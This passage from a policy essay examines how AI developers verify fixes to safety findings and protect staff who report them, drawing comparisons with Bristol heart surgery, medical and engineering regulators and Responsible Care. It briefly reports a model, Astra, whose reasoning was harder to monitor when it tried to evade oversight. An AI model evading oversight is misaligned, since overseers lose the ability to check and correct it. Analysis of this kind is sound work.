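| Declared fixed, passed the retest | 6 |
| **Total** | **20** |

The developer could announce that it has fixed 60% of its findings (12 of 20), but its rate of verified closure is only 30% (6 of 20). The announced figure is too high because two of the 12 fixes have already failed testing. If all four untested fixes work, the developer has fixed ten findings, or 50%. If three of the four work, matching the success rate of the tested fixes, it has fixed nine, or 45%.

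The last estimate depends on how the eight fixes were chosen for retesting. If the developer picked the ones it was surest of, the other four are probably worse. The tester should therefore choose which fixes to retest, either at random or starting with the most dangerous faults. A single percentage can also hide what remains, as NASA's 12 out of 15 did, so the ledger should show how serious each open finding is.

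An AI developer that publishes figures on closed findings should also explain what it counts. For 2025, the NTSB's annual report lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, while its web page lists 67 and 9. A developer could improve its figures by changing what it counts, for example by splitting one easy finding into five rows or merging several difficult ones.

A retest needs enough attempts to be convincing. Suppose an outsider tries 40 new attacks on the repaired customer-support agent from the earlier example, and all of them fail. That doesn't rule out a true success rate of 7%, which would still produce 40 failures in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 attempts, all failing. That may be practical if software can repeat the attack automatically, but if each attempt takes an expert a day, the developer may have to settle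 for less certainty and should say so in the ledger.

A passed retest also applies only to the version the tester examined. A new model may respond differently to the same attack, and a change to the surrounding software may disable the filter. So the developer should keep the test, rerun it on every new version before release, and reopen the finding if the attack works again.

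## Protecting the people who bring the finding

A developer can track only the findings that people report. An employee who notices a fault has to guess how they will be treated for reporting it, and often judges by what happened to the last person who spoke up. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often feared that others would think badly of them.

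Suppose ten engineers know that a monitor is missing alerts, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If a colleague's firing cuts each engineer's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. If only two engineers know, it falls from 51% to 10%. Firing someone therefore reduces the chance of a report by a larger proportion when few people are in a position to make the finding, as with unreleased models.

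Colleagues also need to know exactly which rule a fired employee broke, so that they can follow it and keep reporting problems. Otherwise, their safest course is to avoid everything that employee did, including the reporting.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. A week later, the three gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

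Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He tried to follow OpenAI's policies, according to the letter, but the company was still developing them during the investigation.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. He had been negotiating commitments with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

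Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

The three also deny leaking information for The Information's September 1 article on the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The Next Web (2026) had reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. The researchers say the leak undermined their work on the problem. They had also heard rumours involving a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

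OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that they broke the policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote to staff that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. The leader also strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to admit outside assessors as promised, keep models monitorable and let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers under clear rules.

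Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Someone might use that setting either to leak secrets or to protect their privacy. The missing messages make it harder for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one.

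By the end of October, OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. On October 29, twenty Democrats in the US House asked the company to explain by November 13 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about weak monitoring.

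The public evidence doesn't establish either retaliation or a leak. Both sides may be sincere: OpenAI could have objected to how Korbak talked to METR, not that he did, while Korbak believed he was following normal practice. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

### Judging a dismissal without the evidence

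The dismissals came about a month after both METR's report and the article in The Information, so their timing fits retaliation and a genuine leak inquiry equally well.

OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the rules were still changing. The company could publish the relevant policy and its date without revealing what anyone shared, which would help readers assess these claims.

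Comparing the three with other employees would also help. If colleagues who had raised no concerns also sent outsiders disappearing messages and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated them differently. If it had dismissed others for the same conduct, its account would be more credible.

A change in the employer's explanation can also suggest that the first reason was a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI gave his contact with METR as the reason, whereas Forlini reports that the company did not publicly link the firings to METR. But Korbak is the only public source for what he heard in that meeting, and companies often have legal reasons to say little about dismissals. The researchers' privacy is a weaker reason for silence here, because Balesni has invited OpenAI to send them its specific concerns in writing.

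The best solution would be an independent reviewer whom both sides accept, such as a retired judge. The reviewer would see the confidential evidence, hear from the researchers, and publish findings on whether they broke a rule that existed at the time and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who had done the same without raising safety concerns.

Neither answer would affect the findings themselves. If Korbak did mishandle information, METR's account of the Hugging Face attack would be no less accurate.

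### Earlier disputes

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2018 audit of facial analysis software, was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 when she and colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would agree on a date to leave if it refused. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

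Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had submitted it too late for proper review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. After the paper came out in March 2021, readers could judge its quality, but not the dispute over how Gebru left.

In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

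OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared notes on AI safety with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive, and had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Balesni's account in 2026 is very similar, which suggests that OpenAI had still not made its rules on outside contacts clear to staff, or that some of them ignored the rules.

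A firing is even harder to assess when the employer cites an unrelated reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing.

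#### Contracts that bought silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing company equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, Sayidali and colleagues report.

After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also banned criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

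In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to end such agreements and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed.

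### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and posted his reasons on social media. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), he testified to the New York City Council on October 5 at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

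Coxon said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI if companies continued on their current path, and that this could end in extinction. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that he and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay in response to the resignation, calling on the industry to slow down. At the hearing, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta said they were focused on safety, and company representatives were open to some of the council's proposals.

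Amodei could agree with much of Coxon's warning without admitting a specific fault at Anthropic, because the warning was a forecast about the whole industry. An outsider can't rerun a forecast the way METR could rerun a failed test. The publicity did not produce a federal law that month. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

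### What happened to people who exposed fraud

Some of the best evidence on whistleblowers comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

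In 82% of the cases where the whistleblowing employee's name was known, that person was fired, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who raised the alarm about children's heart surgery in Bristol, England, eventually moved to Australia to work.

Money seems to encourage reporting. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Such claims are especially common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study but only 14% of those in other industries. The researchers found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous cases.

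The comparison isn't an experiment, and healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards. The study also covers only frauds that came to light. But a difference of 27 percentage points is large and is what we would expect if rewards make up for some of the career risk.

AI safety findings fit this model imperfectly. Fraud is illegal and usually involves a sum that a court can recover, but an AI system that deceives its testers may not break any law and may not yet have caused any loss.

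### What the law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. California's Labor Code, for instance, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager. It gives much less protection to someone who reports a danger that no rule forbids.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap for developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union extended its general Whistleblower Directive to breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

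| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
| Which concerns | Specific, substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Substantial, specific dangers, security lapses and breaches of federal law |
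| Whom they may tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues able to investigate | Company channels and authorities, and the public in limited circumstances | Federal authorities, Congress and managers |
| External evaluators | Not listed | Not generally | Not listed |

SB 53 doesn't protect many of the people who might notice a problem. An engineer who maintains training computers may see an agent reach the internet, but isn't covered because assessing safety risks isn't part of the job. Contractors, who do much of the red-teaming, aren't covered either. The law also defines a "catastrophic risk" as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so sycophancy of the kind OpenAI found in GPT-4o probably wouldn't qualify.

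The directive covers more people, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, not of danger in general. It also may not help an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco.

None of the three clearly protects a private conversation with an outside evaluator. SB 53 protects an OpenAI safety researcher who reports a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, but it doesn't protect the researcher for telling METR the same thing, even if OpenAI has invited METR to investigate. An evaluator may be better able than the attorney general to check the claim, and a private conversation would usually do the company less harm.

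SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A developer that says the employee "mishandled sensitive information" would then have to support that claim with details in court. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

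### Choosing a protection

An anonymous channel costs little and helps people who fear their manager. It protects them poorly when few people know about the fault, because the report itself may reveal who wrote it. Investigators should be able to use the channel to ask follow-up questions without learning the person's name. Otherwise, they may have to abandon a report that lacks one essential detail.

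**A right to speak to evaluators** lets staff take a finding to someone who can test it. A developer could allow staff to discuss any safety test, incident or monitoring failure with a named evaluator, but exclude trade secrets such as training methods. Evaluators already sign confidentiality agreements, so the added risk of a leak is modest. OpenAI's embedded assessments, by contrast, limit which employees Apollo's staff may interview.

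Direct access to the board lets staff bypass the managers responsible for the schedule, but directors may lack the time or knowledge to investigate. OpenAI staff reportedly took security concerns to the board for years and were not convinced that much had changed. Requiring the board to reply in writing would at least leave a record that it had considered the warning.

**Rewards** may persuade people who would otherwise keep quiet to protect their careers. New York's City Council is considering giving whistleblowers a share of the fines from AI companies that break the law. The rewards would have to be large. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share, the most the SEC's reward programme pays, would come to $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million Kokotajlo risked.

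**An outside ombudsman** could hear concerns in confidence, inspect company records and take a finding to the board without naming its source. The ombudsman could also tell employees in advance whether they may share a particular document. Such a ruling might have prevented much of the dispute over Korbak and Balesni, whichever side is right. The company would probably pay the ombudsman, which is a weakness, so the contract should run for a fixed term and only the board should be able to end it. The EU directive lets companies appoint an outsider to run their internal reporting channel, so reports to an ombudsman appointed this way could have legal protection in the EU.

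A developer that can introduce only one of these measures should probably start with a written right to speak to evaluators, because it costs little and fills a gap in all three laws. An ombudsman would be the best addition, partly because publishing the number of concerns raised each quarter would make a chilling effect visible. If employees raised twelve concerns in the quarter before a disputed dismissal and two in the quarter after it, the board should find out whether the company had become safer or employees were afraid to report problems.

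## Leaving findings to the profession: medicine and engineering

When someone reports a fault, somebody else has to judge the report and act on it. Doctors and engineers have long argued that members of their own profession should do this, because few outsiders can tell a badly performed operation from an unlucky one. Both professions have regulated themselves for generations, so there is plenty of evidence about how their members respond to findings against colleagues.

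### The Bristol heart surgery case

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988. He noticed that heart operations on children took longer there than at the Brompton Hospital in London, and that the children spent longer on the heart-lung machine.

The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* gives the Bristol unit's own figure for its death rate in heart surgery on babies under one in 1989/90 as 37.5%, compared with 18.8% nationally. James Wisheart, the senior surgeon, attributed the difference to a small number of complex operations.

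The small numbers made that explanation hard to refute. If the unit operated on 40 babies that year and 15 died, chance alone would produce at least that many deaths less than 0.5% of the time at the national rate. That would be strong evidence of a problem, but it wouldn't show whether the surgeons were at fault or had treated sicker babies. The unit's death rate also varied, from 12.8% in 1990 to 30% in 1991, so anyone who hoped the service was improving could point to a good year.

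In August 1990, Bolsin wrote to John Roylance, the incoming chief executive. The letter was mainly about the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust, but it mentioned that the death rate for babies was among the highest in the country. Roylance treated it as a letter about the application. Bolsin says Wisheart then rebuked him at a meeting for taking the figures to "outsiders", apparently including Roylance. Wisheart denies that the meeting took place.

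In 1992, Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, began tabulating the results of open-heart surgery on 233 children. Over the next two years, Bolsin took his concerns to professors, consultants, managers and the Department of Health. Several colleagues told him to check the data and show them to the surgeons. He didn't show the surgeons, because he thought he might lose access to the records. He also misclassified four deaths and later apologised.

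In 1994, warnings reached people who could have stopped the operations, with little effect:

- In January, an anaesthetist questioned Wisheart's figures at a meeting. Wisheart and a cardiologist told him that his data must be rubbish, and he sat down.
- In April, the head of anaesthesia arranged a dinner so that Bolsin and Wisheart could discuss the results. Nobody discussed them. Three days later, Wisheart told the hospital's board that the unit was getting excellent results.
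- In July, the head of anaesthesia tried to show Roylance a letter from colleagues about "unacceptably high mortality" in one operation. The inquiry found that Roylance refused to read it.
- The same month, Bolsin gave an envelope of data to a Department of Health official in a taxi. The official filed it without looking at the contents, though he did write to the hospital asking for reassurance.

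On January 11, 1995, nine doctors met to decide whether the unit's other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, should operate on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. They found no clinical reason to cancel, and only Bolsin objected. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an independent review of the service, but he didn't tell the others. The inquiry had little doubt that the doctors would have made other arrangements if they had known. Joshua died after the operation, and the hospital then brought in outside reviewers.

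The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Summary*, published in 2001, estimates that 30 to 35 more babies under one died after open-heart surgery in Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. The inquiry's experts rejected Wisheart's explanation that the patients were sicker. Inexperience was only a small part of the cause. *Mortality and volume of cases in paediatric cardiac surgery*, a letter in the *British Medical Journal*, cites an analysis that attributed 12% to 17% of the excess deaths to the low number of operations.

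### Why Bristol took so long to act

The inquiry described the staff as caring and well-motivated, but found that a few people held too much power. Wisheart was both the hospital's medical director and its senior heart surgeon, so Roylance relied on Wisheart for advice about Wisheart's own work. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Learning from Bristol* notes that the health service had a procedure called the "Three Wise Men" for dealing with doubts about a doctor. Wisheart had at one time held two of the three positions from which hospitals chose the wise men.

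The hospital also planned to hire a specialist children's surgeon and bring the service together on one site, and it eventually did both. Senior staff could therefore mistake a warning that the service was dangerous for a complaint that it wasn't yet ideal. An AI developer that already plans to replace its monitoring software could make the same mistake with a report that the current software is missing attacks.

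Nobody outside the hospital was monitoring quality. The national group that designated specialist centres thought the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were doing it, while the college thought the group or the hospital was. In 1986, the group's medical secretary, Norman Halliday, said he couldn't pursue a complaint about Bristol because no evidence came with it. In 1992 he received the death rates, but said nobody had told him they indicated a problem.

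Bolsin could have handled some of this better. The inquiry understood why he feared Wisheart, but not why he avoided Dhasmana, who had sought retraining and stopped performing one operation after poor results. Still, the inquiry found Bolsin's data "broadly accurate" and concluded that he was right to persist. He was asking for a discussion, so his data didn't have to be perfect. An error in four cases justified rechecking the figures but didn't justify ignoring them.

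In June 1998, the General Medical Council (GMC), the doctors' professional regulator, struck Wisheart and Roylance off the medical register and restricted Dhasmana to operating on adults for three years (Laurance, 1998, *Ban for baby death doctors*). This was nearly eight years after Bolsin's letter, and Wisheart and Roylance had already retired.

### How often American doctors report colleagues

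Surveys suggest that doctors outside Bristol also hesitate to report one another. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) surveyed American doctors in seven specialties, and 1,891 of the 2,938 eligible replied. In the previous three years, 17% had personally known of a colleague in their hospital, group or practice who was incompetent or whose judgement was impaired, for example by alcohol. Of the doctors who had, 67% reported the most recent case.

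These are doctors' own accounts, so the true reporting rate may be lower. The most common reason for not reporting was a belief that someone else was dealing with the problem (19% of those who knew of a case), followed by a belief that nothing would happen (15%) and fear of retribution (12%). Protecting people from retaliation would therefore remove only one of several reasons for not reporting.

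Where doctors worked seemed to affect whether they reported a colleague. Among doctors who knew of a case, 76% of those in hospitals reported it, compared with 44% in practices of one or two doctors, where a report may mean accusing a business partner. The rate was 45% for doctors trained abroad and 73% for American graduates, perhaps because the foreign-trained doctors felt less secure. Matthew Wynia of the American Medical Association called the results "jarring" in an editorial quoted in Scientific American's *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues*.

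### What hospitals and licensing boards do with a report

A doctor who reports a colleague usually reports to the hospital. If the hospital restricts the colleague's right to treat patients there for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, federal law requires it to notify the National Practitioner Data Bank. Other hospitals and state licensing boards consult the data bank so that a dangerous doctor can't simply move to another hospital. In return for reporting, hospitals get legal immunity for their internal reviews.

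Levine and Wolfe (2009), in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, found that 49% of American hospitals had never reported a doctor in the data bank's first 17 years. The government had expected 5,000 reports a year, but the average was 650. Some hospitals kept suspensions under 31 days to avoid reporting them. The law allows the government to withdraw a hospital's immunity if it repeatedly fails to report, but by November 2008 the government had never done so.

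The problem has persisted. According to the Pulitzer Center's *She Felt ‘Like a Human Septic Tank.’* (2023), about 45% of hospitals had never reported. It also described another loophole, in which a doctor who resigns before an official investigation starts may leave no record. Some hospitals break the rules. *Hospitals Underreport to NPDB, Creating Doubt* describes a health system that investigated two surgeons for more than 30 days, let both resign while on leave and reported neither.

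A small hospital with a dozen doctors may go many years without needing to restrict one, so a lack of reports doesn't always mean that a hospital is hiding something. Singh's analysis in *National Practitioner Data Bank* found that rural hospitals were about 80% less likely to report than those in cities. Penalties also seem to make a difference. The Center for Health Journalism's *Public Citizen data on hospital laggards deserves second look* quotes a finding that hospitals in states with strong penalties were 40% more likely to have made a report than those in states with none, after adjusting for differences between the hospitals.

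State boards can take away a doctor's licence, but they often do nothing after a hospital has disciplined the doctor. Levine, Oshel and Wolfe, in *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them*, examined 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their privileges between 1990 and 2009. State boards had taken no action against 55% of them, including 220 whom hospitals had disciplined as an immediate threat to health or safety. The head of the boards' federation told HealthLeaders Media that hospitals underreport and that there may be legitimate reasons for some of the gap between hospital and board actions.

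If colleagues report 67% of cases, hospitals act on every report, and boards act on 45% of the doctors whom hospitals discipline, then boards act in about 30% of cases (0.67 × 0.45). This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different groups of doctors. The true share is probably lower because hospitals don't act on every report, though some cases don't justify action against a licence.

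### How Britain changed its medical regulator

Bristol was one of two scandals that discredited the GMC. In the other, Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered around 250 patients over 20 years. Over the following decade, the British government took much of the control over discipline away from doctors.

In 2003, the government set up a body to oversee the regulators of all the health professions, now called the Professional Standards Authority. It reviews their disciplinary decisions and can appeal to the High Court when it thinks one is too lenient to protect the public. Before this, doctors could appeal against harsh decisions, but patients had little recourse if a panel was too lenient with a dangerous doctor.

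The GMC used to require proof to the criminal standard, which meant that a panel had to be sure of the facts. Since 2008 it has used the civil standard, which only requires a panel to find them more likely than not. A panel that thinks there is a 70% chance that a surgeon falsified records now accepts the allegation, which it would have rejected under the old rule. *MDU backs creation of independent adjudicator for GMC cases* (Management in Practice, 2007) reports that the Medical Defence Union, which defends doctors, argued that the change wouldn't make patients safer and might undermine confidence in the system.

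Doctors used to elect many of the General Medical Council's members, which gave those members a reason to please the people they regulated. The council told a later inquiry that from 2009 it had 24 members, all appointed, and that half were not doctors.

The General Medical Council (GMC) wrote the standards for doctors, prosecuted doctors and judged the cases. In 2008, Parliament created an independent adjudicator to take over the judging. A witness who had recommended the new body, quoted in TheyWorkForYou's *Further written evidence to be reported to the House* (2007), had warned that it also had to be independent of the government. A later government abolished it before it had heard a case. In 2012, the GMC set up its own tribunal service, which makes its decisions separately but is still part of the GMC.

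#### Whether the reforms worked

Children's heart surgery became much safer, but mostly before these changes. Paul Aylin and colleagues reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004 that the death rate for open-heart surgery on babies in Bristol fell from 29% in 1991–1995 to 3% in 1999–2002, and from 12% to 4% across England. Bristol's new surgeon, a single site, better techniques and closer attention to results are more likely causes than GMC reform, which had barely begun.

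There is better evidence that the outside authority corrects mistakes. It appeals against only a small fraction of the decisions it reviews, and it wins or settles most of those appeals. This suggests that panels are sometimes too lenient and that the appeals correct some of those decisions. The appeal results don't show how many patients the appeals protect.

The reforms did less to help a finding reach the GMC. In 2003, colleagues began raising concerns about Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in the English Midlands, but his hospital didn't suspend him until 2011. He had left breast tissue behind in cancer operations and operated on other patients who didn't need surgery. Ian Kennedy, who had chaired the Bristol inquiry, investigated and described a similar failure to act on what colleagues knew.

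Tougher discipline can also make doctors less candid. The GMC's own tribunal suspended Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died, but in 2018 the GMC persuaded the High Court to strike her off. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension. Many doctors said the case had made them afraid to write honestly about their mistakes, and the government promised to remove the GMC's right to appeal against its tribunals' decisions.

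### Engineers' licences

An engineer's professional duty to the public comes before the employer's instructions. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

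Licensing bodies can reprimand or fine engineers, restrict their work, or take away their licences. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the design. One had put his professional seal on the drawings, which made it hard for him to argue that someone else was responsible for checking them.

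Many American engineers work outside this system, because most states let manufacturers employ engineers without licences. A firm building a bridge needs a licensed engineer to approve the design, but a firm making a dishwasher usually doesn't. AI developers currently don't usually need that approval for their products either.

Even where licensing is strong, engineers have had trouble regulating themselves, as happened in three Canadian provinces:

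- **Ontario.** The roof of a shopping mall in Elliot Lake collapsed in 2012, killing two people, a few weeks after an inspection had found it structurally sound. A public inquiry recommended in 2014 that Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO), the licensing body, make continuing education compulsory within 18 months. In 2019, an external review led by Harry Cayton, a former head of Britain's Professional Standards Authority, found that PEO still hadn't done so. It also criticised PEO for slow handling of complaints and for giving too much attention to its members' interests. PEO had commissioned the review itself and accepted its recommendations, but continuing education became compulsory only in 2023.
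- **Quebec.** A public inquiry heard that engineering firms had rigged bids for public contracts and made illegal political donations. The engineers' order had a large number of disciplinary cases to investigate, but its finances were weak and its members resisted higher fees. In 2016, the provincial government placed it under trusteeship, and the order regained its independence in 2019.
- **British Columbia.** A mine's waste dam failed at Mount Polley in 2014, and a later review questioned the province's heavy reliance on professionals whom companies hired. The Professional Governance Act, passed in 2018, gave a government superintendent power to oversee the regulators of engineers and several other professions. It requires professionals to report a colleague whose work may cause significant harm, and forbids employers to punish them for it.

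In Quebec, professionals who vote on their membership fees could limit the money available to investigate them. An AI industry body funded by developers would have the same weakness if they could cut its budget when it began to investigate them. A levy fixed for several years would make that harder.

A duty to report like the one British Columbia places on engineers could be especially useful to AI developers' staff. An engineer who has to report a danger can tell an angry manager that keeping quiet would have put their licence at risk. An AI researcher who reports the same kind of danger without such a duty is making a personal choice, which the employer can more easily treat as disloyalty.

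### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

AI developers make their safety commitments as companies, so an industry programme may be a closer comparison than a licensing body. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt codes on pollution, accidents and dealing with the public. During the 1990s, the association didn't require outside checks on compliance or expel companies that fell short.

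Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that American law required plants to disclose. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and industry.

Companies that joined tended to pollute more than comparable companies that didn't, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing the work it required, because nobody punished them for failing to do it.

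The comparison doesn't prove that membership slowed companies down. Those that chose to join may have differed in ways the study didn't measure. The programme may also have helped non-members, perhaps by spreading better practices, which would hide some of its benefit.

Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to deal with the first problem by statistically adjusting for companies' choice to join. They covered the years 1988 to 2001 and reached strikingly different results:

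| | Effect of membership on a plant |
|---|---|
| Toxicity-weighted pollution | About 16% higher |
| Accidents | About 69% lower, or three fewer a year per 100 plants |

The accident estimate is large but uncertain, because serious accidents are rare. If both results are right, one explanation is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Members may have used the programme to learn how to do things that were already in their interest. AI developers might similarly share good methods for preventing the theft of their models while making less progress on harms that fall mostly on other people.

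Enforcement may also affect who joins. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industries' programmes and found that Responsible Care had attracted the worse polluters but the forestry industry's programme, which expelled members, had not. The chemical association later tightened its programme, and by the mid-2000s it required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The studies of Responsible Care cover the earlier, weaker version, so they are poor evidence about the current one.

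### What colleagues do better than outsiders

Bristol is also evidence that professional expertise matters. Parents couldn't have known that an operation was taking too long, and Department of Health officials had the death rates but didn't understand them. Bolsin recognised the problem because he had seen the same surgery elsewhere. The hospital failed in how it treated a colleague's judgement, so replacing colleagues with less knowledgeable inspectors might have made the problem harder to find.

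Professionals may also speak more openly to one another than to a regulator, which is why Congress protected hospitals' internal reviews from many lawsuits. But patients can't look up the data bank's records on individual doctors, so they depend on hospitals and boards to use them.

A profession can move quickly too. In 1985, anaesthetists at Harvard's teaching hospitals agreed on minimum standards for monitoring patients during surgery, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted a national version the following year. A law could easily have taken longer. The Harvard doctors knew what to do, but they also had an outside incentive to do it soon, because the hospitals' insurer was paying large sums for anaesthesia accidents.

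### What AI developers share with these bodies, and what they lack

AI developers' safety frameworks have much in common with Responsible Care. In both, industry experts write the rules, companies adopt them partly to reassure the public, and nobody can expel a company for a breach. The table compares the developers' commitments with stronger arrangements.

| | British doctors | British Columbia's engineers | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI developers' voluntary commitments |
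|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few; each company writes its own framework |
| Loss of the right to practise | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to report dangerous colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No common duty |
| Outside oversight of the regulator | Yes | Yes | No | No regulator to oversee |
| Comparable data on results | For some kinds of surgery | Limited | Yes, because the law required it | Limited |

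A licence would change an individual engineer's position more than another company pledge would. Engineers who could lose their licence for falsely stating that a model's monitoring works would have a reason to resist a manager who wants the statement quickly. But licensing needs agreed standards of competent work, and AI safety has few. A licensing body set up now might punish people for departing from methods that turn out to be wrong. It could start with duties that don't depend on settled science, such as recording failed tests, not misleading evaluators and reporting serious dangers.

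Because there are only a few leading AI developers, they can learn about one another's conduct more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could. But for the same reason, an association that expelled one of the largest developers would lose much of its own importance, and the company might lose very little. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, shares safety research and guidance but doesn't appear to have a public procedure for disciplining members.

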